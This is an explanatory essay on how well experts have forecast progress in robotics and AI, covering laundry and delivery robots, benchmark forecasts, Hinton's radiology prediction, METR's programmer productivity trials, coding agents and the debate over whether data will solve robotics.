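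Whether robots have achieved delivery depends even more on the definition. Rivière and Denain rated food delivery as a pilot deployment because wheeled robots and drones already bring meals to paying customers in several places. Brooks does not count the wheeled robots, because a person loads the food, the customer takes it out, and a remote operator stands by in case of trouble. The robots have automated the trip along the street, which is what Rivière and Denain were assessing, but not the last ten yards, which include front steps, a door and handling the package. Brooks now doubts that anyone will deploy a robot for those ten yards this decade, and thinks there may not even be a demonstration.

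In 2025 Rodney Brooks added a stronger prediction about hands, writing that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. If he is right, engineers will have less than four years to meet his own 2040 deadline for dexterous robot hands, unless "dexterous" means something well short of human. The robots that turned keys and spread peanut butter without a sense of touch are weak evidence against his view that current training methods can't cope with forces, because they were only 52% reliable and used simple grippers, not hands.

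The Beijing races support two complaints about humanoids that Brooks listed in January. He wrote that they can't get up after a fall without human help and that their batteries last minutes rather than hours. Three months later, the winner of the half-marathon beat the human record but needed people to put it back on its feet, and the organisers had judges log battery changes.

### One laundry robot, several verdicts

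The same folding robot can pass or fail depending on who is judging it. Sunday's robot is a good example because the company has published the robot's speed and success rate.

| What the robot has to do | Does it pass? |
|---|---|
| Fold unfamiliar garments in a demonstration | Yes |
| Fold basic items acceptably, taking up to ten times as long as a person (Rivière and Denain's task) | Probably |
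| Fold as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee (the 2016 survey) | No, it is too slow |
| Fold everything in a household's laundry basket without help | Not shown, since its test left out socks and underwear |
| Do enough chores for an ordinary household to buy it | Not yet |

Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would have a large market, even at around $20,000. A professional cleaner in America costs about $175 a visit, so a household that pays for one every week would recover the price in a little over two years. Sunday's robot already folds reliably enough, but few people will pay $20,000 for folding alone, and no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen by February.

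Speed matters much less at home than it does under the 2016 survey's criterion. At 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment, a load of 15 takes about 33 minutes, which is too slow for a shop but hardly matters to someone who is out at work. A laundry robot could therefore succeed as a household product years before any robot meets the criterion. A robot could also meet the criterion by matching a shop worker at a folding table, but fail as a household product because it can't carry the basket upstairs.

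## Have experts judged office, medical and software applications any better?

Experts have also made large mistakes about AI for work that consists of reading, writing and looking at pictures on a screen, sometimes expecting too much and sometimes too little. Physical difficulties, such as sagging cloth in laundry or moving traffic at roadworks, are therefore probably not the only reason they misjudged robots and driverless cars.

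### Exams that machines passed early

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI. Of the 172 questions, 38 have come due. Three of these were about how well AI systems would score on benchmarks, or standard tests: MATH (school competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

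| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An event with an 8.6% chance should happen about once in twelve tries, so the olympiad result alone doesn't prove the specialists wrong. But all four results were surprising in the same direction. Better language models probably raised all the scores together, so the specialists may have made one misjudgment rather than four.

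The superforecasters did worse than the specialists on every AI test, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel made a similar mistake three years later. In November and December 2025, panelists forecast the best score any AI model would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

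The institute warns that the problems change each quarter, so later scores could be lower. A reader commenting under the post adds that the hard section had only 15 problems, which makes each one worth nearly seven percentage points. The median forecast for 2026 was therefore equivalent to solving two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Luck matters a great deal with so few problems, and a model that solves five out of 15 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The panel was too pessimistic, but a gap of three problems is weak evidence of how far off its forecast was.

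### Hinton and the radiologists

The best-known mistake in the other direction is Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind the breakthrough in image recognition, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Quartz's *Will Nvidia kill the radiology stars* (2023) has the fuller wording. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that the two prominent AI researchers on stage with Hinton did not object. Gans himself found the argument compelling.

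Radiology looked like an easy target for AI, because the scans are digital and the questions about them often have clear answers. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a 2017 model called CheXNet detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By the end of 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,094 AI devices for radiology, about three-quarters of all the medical AI devices it had authorised (AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*).

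The number of radiologists in America has grown by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% after Hinton's remark, according to a New York Times feature of May 2025, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*. But the population grew too, and the number of radiologists per 100,000 Americans rose only from 11.1 in 2010 to 11.5 in 2022, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. Rising pay and long-unfilled vacancies are stronger evidence than the headcount that hospitals want more radiologists than they can find.

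One reason is that most of the tools are narrow. A typical model looks for one finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. About 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together make up a minority of scans. Works in Progress reports that a model's accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data the developers did not use. One radiologist described a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Home robots also perform worse outside the room they trained in, which suggests that physical contact does not cause this weakness.

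Liability, regulation and payment rules are also obstacles, and better software would not remove them by itself. Some malpractice insurers cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. The FDA demands much stronger evidence for a tool that works without a doctor. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a doctor makes the final reading.

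Radiologists also do other work, such as advising colleagues, supervising scans and teaching. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If software did all the interpreting instantly and perfectly, each radiologist could handle about 56% more work (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56). If a doctor still had to check every image, and checking took half as long as reading, the gain would be only 22%. A reader of the Works in Progress article objected that the study counted meals as part of the working day and included radiologists who mainly perform procedures. For those who mostly read scans, the share is probably well above 36%, so their other work protects them less from automation than people often claim.

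Even a large productivity gain doesn't have to eliminate jobs if hospitals order more scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. In America, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

Hinton could also have learned from software for reading mammograms. Trials in the 1990s suggested that it helped radiologists find more cancers. The FDA approved it in 1998, and by 2010 clinicians were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But in a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. In another study, specialists using the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without them found 68%. Many doctors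 seemed to treat the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film was clear.

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). Read that way, his prediction was partly right, since CheXNet beat radiologists at one diagnosis within about a year of his remark. But the narrower claim doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists. Gans points out that Hinton was an expert in image analysis, but that the number of radiologists a country should train depends on many things outside his expertise. Training takes five or six years, so closing the courses in 2016 would have started to reduce the supply of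 new specialists in 2021 or 2022 and made the present shortage worse.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", a claim disputed in the AuntMinnie opinion piece that quotes him, *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. If Katz is right, Hinton's error owes more to regulation and less to technical weakness. But better average accuracy would not settle whether AI can replace radiologists, because even a more reliable AI will make some mistakes that a person would not, as Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz notes in Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. In a 2024 survey of radiologists, 70% viewed AI tools positively but only 46% said the tools' accuracy had met expectations, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality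 is far more complicated* (2026).

### A trial with 16 programmers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied whether AI tools helped experienced programmers finish real work faster. The trial, run by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, is a fairer test of expert judgment than Hinton's remark because METR collected the forecasts before anyone knew the result.

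Between February and June 2025, sixteen programmers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each programmer listed tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether to allow generative AI. They allowed it on 136 tasks, where programmers could use any AI tool or none, and banned it on the other 110. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude models, which were among the best available. The programmers earned $150 an hour, recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including corrections after a colleague's review.

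The researchers measured the percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

They also gave 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts a detailed description of the trial and asked them to predict the result. The researchers paid experts more for closer predictions, usually up to $50. The last column applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

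| | Change in time | 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The tools slowed the programmers down. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time, but the whole range is far from what either group of experts predicted. The machine learning experts did no better than the economists. The programmers did not notice the slowdown, even though they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest.

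Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The programmers expected too much of the tools. They knew the projects so well that they needed little help, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. The AI was also unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

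The experts may have relied too much on earlier experiments. In one, programmers with an AI tool built a very simple web server 56% faster. That was a small, self-contained job, and the AI had probably seen many similar programs in training. Becker and colleagues also warn against relying too much on their own result, which may not hold for new projects or unfamiliar code. METR (2025) later wrote that people's inability to estimate the speed-up is a much more reliable finding than the slowdown itself.

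### The 2026 follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It involved 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Follow-up, returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
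| Follow-up, new programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR calls the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore tended to leave out the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains. A pay cut to $50 an hour probably discouraged some people too. Time also became harder to measure, since programmers could do something else while the AI worked.

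METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, and that the trial understates the speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and programmers. Using assumptions chosen to give a high figure, it estimates a speed-up of about 20%. Even that is about half of what the experts had forecast for the weaker tools of early 2025, although nobody knows how much the programmers who stayed away would have gained.

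The follow-up suggests that the experts were right about the direction but wrong about the timing, which is what Hinton says about his own prediction. The original forecasts were still wrong, because they were about a particular group using particular tools.

### Why a good score can mislead

In most of these cases, experts underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated how much useful work it would do. The 2022 tournament shows a similar contrast outside AI, since its participants were too optimistic about climate technology, which companies have to build and sell. The specialists' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

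A benchmark is easier than a job partly because its makers have already chosen the question, supplied the information and decided what counts as an answer. Developers of medical AI, for example, often leave out blurred images and cases on which experts disagree. Becker and colleagues at METR had early evidence from their programmers' own projects that an AI working alone could often write the main part of a new feature, but usually left out documentation or tests that the project required. Such code would have passed a benchmark that checked only whether the feature worked, even though the project's reviewers would have sent it back.

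The two kinds of error can partly cancel out. Suppose a researcher in 2022 expected AI to pass some professional exam in 2030 and to be useful in that profession a year later. If AI passes in 2025 but takes six years to become useful, the forecast of 2031 is right, although both steps behind it were wrong. But when AI passes the exam five years early, the researcher may also move the second date five years earlier, to 2026, which would make the forecast wrong.

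The pattern has exceptions. Playing a computer game is much more like a test than a job, yet Levermore judged that game playing had advanced more slowly than ESPAI respondents expected in 2016. Machines have also taken over some useful work on a huge scale. Works in Progress reports that they make 94% of the moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. A wrongly deleted post matters far less than a missed tumour, and the company can restore it.

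### Coding agents

The most important exception is the coding agent, a program that edits files, runs commands and corrects its own errors with little supervision. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who once ran AI at Tesla, called the excitement about such agents "exaggerated" in October 2025. By late January 2026 he was describing a phase shift, according to the blog post *AI made developers slower. Then December happened* (2026). His October remark may have been fair to the agents that existed then, but anyone who took it to mean that useful agents were years away would have been wrong within months.

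METR's researchers seem to have been surprised too. They had written in July 2025 that large speed-ups might come soon, yet the trial they began in August depended on programmers being willing to do half their tasks without AI. By February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was making about 4% of the changes to code on GitHub, the main website for sharing software. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and found that half used Claude Code regularly. On average they had been using coding agents for only seven months. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply, so the share of the whole profession using Claude Code regularly could be much lower.

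Even with that caveat, people routinely rely on coding agents, and adoption was much faster than Brooks's twenty years for deployment at scale would suggest. Programmers can adopt a tool without asking a regulator or an insurer. They can also test most code within minutes and undo a bad change, whereas a radiologist cannot undo a missed cancer. These differences probably explain more of the contrast with radiology than any difference in the software's capability.

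Heavy use doesn't show how much the agents help. The median respondent to METR's survey claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked about value. METR suggests that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive data display that their project hardly needs.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the experienced programmers in METR's first trial. The two groups did different work, so both results could be true. But METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the published work of only two of them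 and is confident that both were exaggerating.

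## Do robotics researchers now agree on how far off general-purpose robots are?

A general-purpose robot is one machine that can do many different physical jobs in unfamiliar places. Most roboticists who have argued about such robots in public expect them eventually but do not think they are close. They disagree about what is missing, and very few will name a year. These robots are much harder to introduce than coding agents, which programmers took up within months on computers they already had, because somebody has to build each robot, pay for it and trust it near people.

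### How a robot learns from examples

Much of the disagreement is about robot foundation models. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text on the internet and can, for instance, describe a photograph. They then add a part that produces movements. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a blog post by a robotics practitioner, calls the result a vision-language-action model. It takes in camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel", and predicts a short movement. The robot makes the movement, the cameras take new images, and the model predicts the next one.

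To teach the model, people record examples of the task. In the simplest method, engineers adjust the model's internal numbers, w, to make this error as small as possible:

E(w) = average of |a − f(o, w)|²

Here o is what the cameras saw at one moment of a recording, together with the instruction, a is the movement the person made next, and f(o, w) is the movement the model predicts. This method can fail when people do the same task in different ways. If half of them reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest error is the average of the two, which goes into the cup. Many newer models therefore use diffusion, which starts from a random movement and corrects it in steps until it resembles the recorded ones, so the model can settle on one side.

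Many of the recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the same task again and again while a computer stores the video and the position of every motor. Ken Goldberg (2025) compares this to puppetry in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*.

Recording demonstrations for robots to learn from has become much cheaper. Researchers used to push a $30,000 robot arm through the motions by hand. According to *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a complete four-armed kit based on a project called ALOHA now costs only slightly more than one such arm. Another project, UMI, records demonstrations without a robot. People do tasks in ordinary places with a specially designed handheld tool, and a robot later learns from the recordings.

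Simulation is another source of data, and it works well for robots that fly or walk but is unreliable for robots that handle things. Goldberg explains that handling an object depends on exactly how edges and surfaces touch, on tiny deformations, and on friction that changes with microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. This fits the results from 2026, when robots outran people but still folded shirts far more slowly than people do.

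Internet videos show plenty of people cooking and folding laundry, but the images are flat, so a computer has to work out the exact three-dimensional path of each finger. Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to solve that problem in the foreseeable future. The videos also don't record how hard a hand is pressing.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has tried to quantify the shortage. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. He takes the conversion to years from a 2024 post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, one of the companies training robots on large collections of recordings.

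A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose a model learns from 15 trillion tokens (word fragments that average about three-quarters of a word) and that a person reads 240 words a minute without ever sleeping. The reading would take

15,000,000,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 240 ≈ 47 billion minutes, or about 89,000 years.

The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of in August 2025 held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had produced in less than a year. At that pace, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much data for robots as chatbots have.

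Goldberg doesn't expect the pace to stay the same. He writes that he hopes to see general-purpose robots himself, and he uses the figure to argue that companies must collect data differently. In these calculations, the waiting time depends almost entirely on the assumed pace.

| Pace of collection | Time to collect 100,000 years of data |
|---|---|
| One year of data per year | 100,000 years |
| 5.5 years of data per year, the average at Goldberg's company Ambi Robotics | about 18,000 years |
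| One year of data in the first year, then doubling annually | about 17 years |
| 30,000 robots, each recording eight hours a day | 10 years |

The cost would be high but not absurd. A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours, so at $20 an hour, teleoperators' wages would total roughly $17.5 billion. China invested $10.8 billion in robotics and related AI in 2025 alone.

Hours are a poor measure of training data, though, if the robots keep doing the same thing. Brooks mentions a Sawyer, an upper-body robot from his former company Rethink Robotics, that shut down in late 2025 after 35,236 hours of operation, including work in an Oregon factory. That is four years of non-stop operation, or four times the length of the largest dataset in Goldberg's comparison, but a general model trained on a recording of it would have learned very little about kitchens. Goldberg says one reason industry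 saves so little of its robots' data is that the work is so repetitive.

The estimate also assumes that robots need about as many hours of examples as chatbots do. They may need fewer, because a vision-language-action model has already learned from the internet what towels and cups look like. But they may also need more, because a robot that grips slightly to one side may drop the glass, while a chatbot that picks a slightly odd word is still useful. The hours also differ, because an hour of robot recording contains far more numbers than an hour of reading, though most of them barely change from one moment to the next.

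Goldberg's comparison is therefore good evidence that robot data are scarce, but it doesn't help much in predicting when general-purpose robots will arrive. He was still making the argument in January 2026, in an interview with Jim Euchner titled *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*.

### Will data solve robotics?

In May 2025 the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) ended in Atlanta with a debate on whether "data will solve robotics and automation". The conference had 7,006 registered participants (ICRA, 2025), and the practitioner's blog post describes a packed auditorium. Goldberg moderated, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* sets out the arguments.

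Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for learning from data. Rus accepted that physics works elegantly in controlled settings, but said that nobody can write equations that cover folding laundry or working safely beside a person. Her laboratory uses wearable sensors to record volunteers' gaze, joint movements and fingertip pressure as they chop vegetables and pour liquids. Robots trained on these recordings can learn to handle problems a programmer might never have thought of, such as an ingredient slipping.

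Tedrake described a two-armed robot with simple grippers that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. Engineers used to program by hand how such a robot should recover from each kind of mistake. As his team added recordings of more tasks, the robot began to recover without that programming. He and Rus pointed out that people built sailing ships and combustion engines long before they understood the science behind them, so working robots may come before a theory of why they work.

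An experiment by the robotics company Sunday is more precise evidence for this side. Its home robot mostly failed in new settings until the company added broad training data, and hand-written rules played no part in the improvement.

What the last few percentage points cost is less clear. In many learning systems, the failure rate F falls as a power of the amount of data D:

F = c × D^(−k)

Sunday's failure rate in new settings fell from 10% to 4% as the share of broad data rose from 12% to 50%, which gives k ≈ 0.64. If failures kept falling along that curve, reaching a failure rate of 0.1% would take about 150 times as much data as Sunday's whole dataset. But the two rates are based on only five and two failures, each in 50 trials. If the second set of trials had produced one failure instead of two, the estimate would be about seven times the dataset. The company's results are therefore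 almost no help in estimating how much data very high reliability would require.

Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University argued for mathematical models. Kaelbling warned of systems "that work, until they suddenly don't", an unacceptable risk where people could get hurt. Billard argued that language is a misleading precedent for robotics, because robots have little real-world data, limited simulations and an endless variety of tasks. Park thought engineers could use known principles of motion and force to decide which data to collect.

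Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech wanted to combine learning from data with knowledge of physics. In his examples of robots handling objects with a partner, robots trained only on raw data struggled with unusual cases that a model containing some physics could predict.

The two sides disagreed less than the debate's title suggests. Tedrake said robotics would probably need both data and models, and that the open question was which should lead. He also said large models of the kind used for language would not be enough, because robots need sensors for force and touch.

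The motion didn't mention a date, either. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the debate, describes its subject in the summary as the "long-term influence" of learning from large sets of demonstrations. Tedrake, who argued for data, said that solving robotics "may take decades". A roboticist on either side could have expected general-purpose robots to be thirty years away.

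Wang, who attended, recalls that most of the live audience leaned towards "false", and attributes this to their experience of using such models in messy surroundings. Wang gives no count, and even an exact one would be hard to interpret, since people could choose "false" either because they thought robots would need data plus models or because they doubted that anything would solve robotics soon. *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (Grassmann, 2025) quotes another question from the announcement, "Are home humanoids overhyped?" A poll on that question would have been more informative.

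### Goldberg's case for engineering

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually beat everything else. He cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which he takes to show that systems trained on data have overtaken even the best hand-built analysis in AI. But he objects to relying on data alone over the next few years, because the varied data needed to train general-purpose robots would come from such robots, which don't exist yet. He proposes using traditional engineering to make narrower robots reliable enough to sell, then collecting data from them as they work.

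Traditional methods can replace a lot of data because some of what a robot must know is plain geometry. Take a flat arm with two links of lengths a and b. If the elbow bends by an angle θ from straight, the distance r from shoulder to hand satisfies

r² = a² + b² + 2ab cos θ

If both links are 40 cm long and a parcel is 40 cm from the shoulder, then cos θ = −0.5 and the elbow must bend by 120 degrees. The robot can calculate this exactly without any examples. Engineers can also test this part separately from the part that recognises the parcel, and replace either one when a better version is available. A model that goes directly from camera images to movements has to learn the geometry from recordings, and when it fails it can be hard to tell which part of the problem it got wrong.

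Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, combines learning with such methods in its parcel-sorting machines. In four years, the machines sorted over 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, which works out to about 520 packages an hour. They drop a package "a few times an hour", and people then help. If "a few" means three, the machines handle about 99.4% of packages without help.

Goldberg calls the arrangement a data flywheel. A company earns money from robots that record data as they work, uses the data to improve them, and then moves on to a related skill. Ambi, for example, went from sorting packages to stacking them. Goldberg has been told that Waymo's cars use a similar mixture of learning and engineering, and he gives merging onto highways as an example of a related skill for them.

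Ambi has collected far more data than the one-year dataset in Goldberg's comparison, without paying extra for teleoperators. But all of it comes from handling packages, and stacking boxes is very different from emptying a dishwasher. If companies can only move from one skill to the next, the flywheel may produce many good specialised machines without producing a general one. Goldberg has a financial interest in this approach, but he also has evidence from paying customers, which most advocates of pure learning do not.

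*Maybe Data Really is All You Need* is by a practitioner who used to share Goldberg's preference for planning and separate modules but has moved towards the other side. The author still expects future robots to have modules, but thinks engineers will train them together and divide them according to the available data rather than a plan made in advance. The author also accepts that teleoperation will stop being enough, and that robots will eventually have to improve through their own practice. The post concludes that data will solve robotics "eventually", but gives no date.

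### Hands, touch and falling robots

Rodney Brooks thinks that more of the data companies now collect would not give robots skilled hands. He made this argument in a September 2025 essay on humanoid robots, and his January scorecard divides it into three claims: companies are collecting the wrong data, they are trying to learn the wrong thing, and learning may not be the right approach at all. He is confident that the first two will hold for at least the next ten years but admits that the third may turn out to be wrong.

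People can pick up things they can't see, and can hold several small objects in one hand while moving them about, because they feel what they are touching. Brooks says no humanoid company has released a video of a robot hand doing anything similar, and this is his best evidence. The videos usually show a slow pinch between two fingers.

Brooks is closer to the advocates of data on the need for touch than his tone suggests. Rus records fingertip pressure, and Tedrake wants robots to have tactile sensors. But unlike Brooks, they expect learning to work once it has the right recordings. Physical Intelligence's robots have had patchy success with keys and peanut butter using only cameras, which suggests that touch may matter less than Brooks believes.

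Brooks's prediction that robot hands will stay "pathetic" beyond 2036 is hard to refute, because he also allows that they may improve markedly by then. A robot that could load a dishwasher and fold trousers would transform housework, but its hands might still be far worse than a person's. To test the prediction, forecasters would have to agree on a list of tasks now.

His other objection is that walking humanoids are dangerous to stand beside. He writes that the danger grows roughly with the cube of a robot's weight. Simple mechanics suggests a gentler rule. The energy that a falling robot releases is about

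E = m × g × h

where m is its mass, g is the strength of gravity and h is the height of its centre of mass. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, and its centre of mass falls twice as far, so it releases 16 times the energy. Even by this rule, a robot big enough to lift an adult is much more dangerous than one the size of a child.

The usual safety equipment makes the problem worse. Factory and warehouse robots have a red button that cuts the power to their motors. If someone presses such a button on a robot balancing on two legs, the robot may fall on them. Rethink Robotics had a milder problem, since a person might be under its robot's arm when the power went off. Its engineers designed a circuit that made each unpowered motor act as a strong brake, so the arm came down slowly. Brooks says something similar may be possible for legs, but that somebody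 still has to invent it.

Brooks thinks that "humanoid" robots will soon have wheels, that many will have two-fingered grippers or suction cups, and that some will have one arm or three, but that companies will still call them humanoids. He makes wheeled robots himself, so he would benefit from this outcome. If he is right, he and a manufacturer could disagree in 2036 about whether humanoids had arrived, even if they were describing the same machines.

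### Polls that almost reach roboticists

Roboticists are rarely polled about robots. Toby Walsh surveyed them, but about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). ESPAI includes questions about laundry and house wiring, but its respondents are mostly machine-learning researchers. The audience in Atlanta was made up of roboticists, but they were asked about methods rather than timelines.

A recent wave of the LEAP panel covered robotics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), but the panel has the same limitation as ESPAI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its members as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, so their answers show what people who know about AI in general expect of robots.

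LEAP's median expert puts artificial general intelligence at 2050, if it comes before 2100. That forecast doesn't cover general-purpose robots, because the institute's definition includes only "primarily non-physical" occupations. A panelist could consistently expect artificial general intelligence in 2035 and a robot that can cook in 2060.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and build up a record. By July 2026, 112 forecasters there had together given a 74% chance that, before 2030, a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video would cost less than $20,000.

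That sounds far more optimistic than anything the professors said in Atlanta, but the question's conditions are easier to meet than they look. The price is hardly an obstacle, since Recorded Future's *The Future of Humanoid Robotics* reports that the Chinese company Unitree already sells its R1 humanoid for about $5,500. There is also no required success rate in the headline question. A robot might count if it watched a video of someone wiping a table and then managed it in six out of ten attempts, although no household would rely on it. Someone could give this question a 74% chance and still agree with Tedrake that solving robotics may take decades.

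Forecasters also disagree about the prospects for robots in manual jobs. Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* quotes several of its professional forecasters on jobs such as moving goods in warehouses. Nathan Metzger considers it nearly inevitable that several companies will be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky calls humanoids experimental because they are slow, expensive, power-hungry and not yet good enough at seeing and handling things, though he sees almost unlimited potential once the technology matures. Another forecaster points out that replacing seven million workers would take a great many robots, however capable each one was.

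### Who names a date?

Nearly everyone who makes public forecasts about general-purpose robots, including the professors, has some commercial tie. The table compares the professors' expectations with those of companies that sell robots or financial services.

| Forecaster | Commercial tie | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Russ Tedrake | Toyota Research Institute | Solving robotics may take decades |
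| Ken Goldberg | Co-founded Ambi Robotics and Jacobi Robotics | General-purpose robots will be common one day |
| Rodney Brooks | Makes wheeled warehouse robots | Hands in use stay far below human ability beyond 2036 |
| 1X Technologies | Sells a home humanoid, NEO | First deliveries to American homes in 2026 |
| Head of a humanoid company | Sells humanoids | Humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030 |
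| Bank of America | Serves investors | 3 billion humanoids by 2060 |

None of the three roboticists claims that a general-purpose robot exists or thinks that today's recordings are enough to make one. All three expect useful robots for narrower jobs to come first. They disagree about whether to rely mainly on learning or engineering in the meantime, and about whether better data could make robots skilled with their hands within ten years. On timing, Tedrake's "decades" is vague, Goldberg gives no year, and Brooks says only what won't have happened by 2036. Three people can't represent a whole field, but their views are compatible with one another, and none is consistent with one in ten American homes having a humanoid by 2030.

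The early dates come mainly from people who sell robots or chips. The Robot Report lists Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among those who believe humanoids will do surgery, factory work and household service within a few years. *The $15 billion bet* (Buntz, 2025) quotes a prediction that many homes will have a humanoid, "but probably not until 2030". People in the industry can consider 2030 a cautious estimate, but in 2018 Brooks gave that year as the earliest possible date for an expensive robot that could get around almost any home.

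Even if general-purpose robots worked, companies would still have to build them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) imagine that robots suddenly learn most manual work, and ask how fast factories and component suppliers could expand. Demand would be nearly unlimited in that scenario, but robots can't be copied the way software can.

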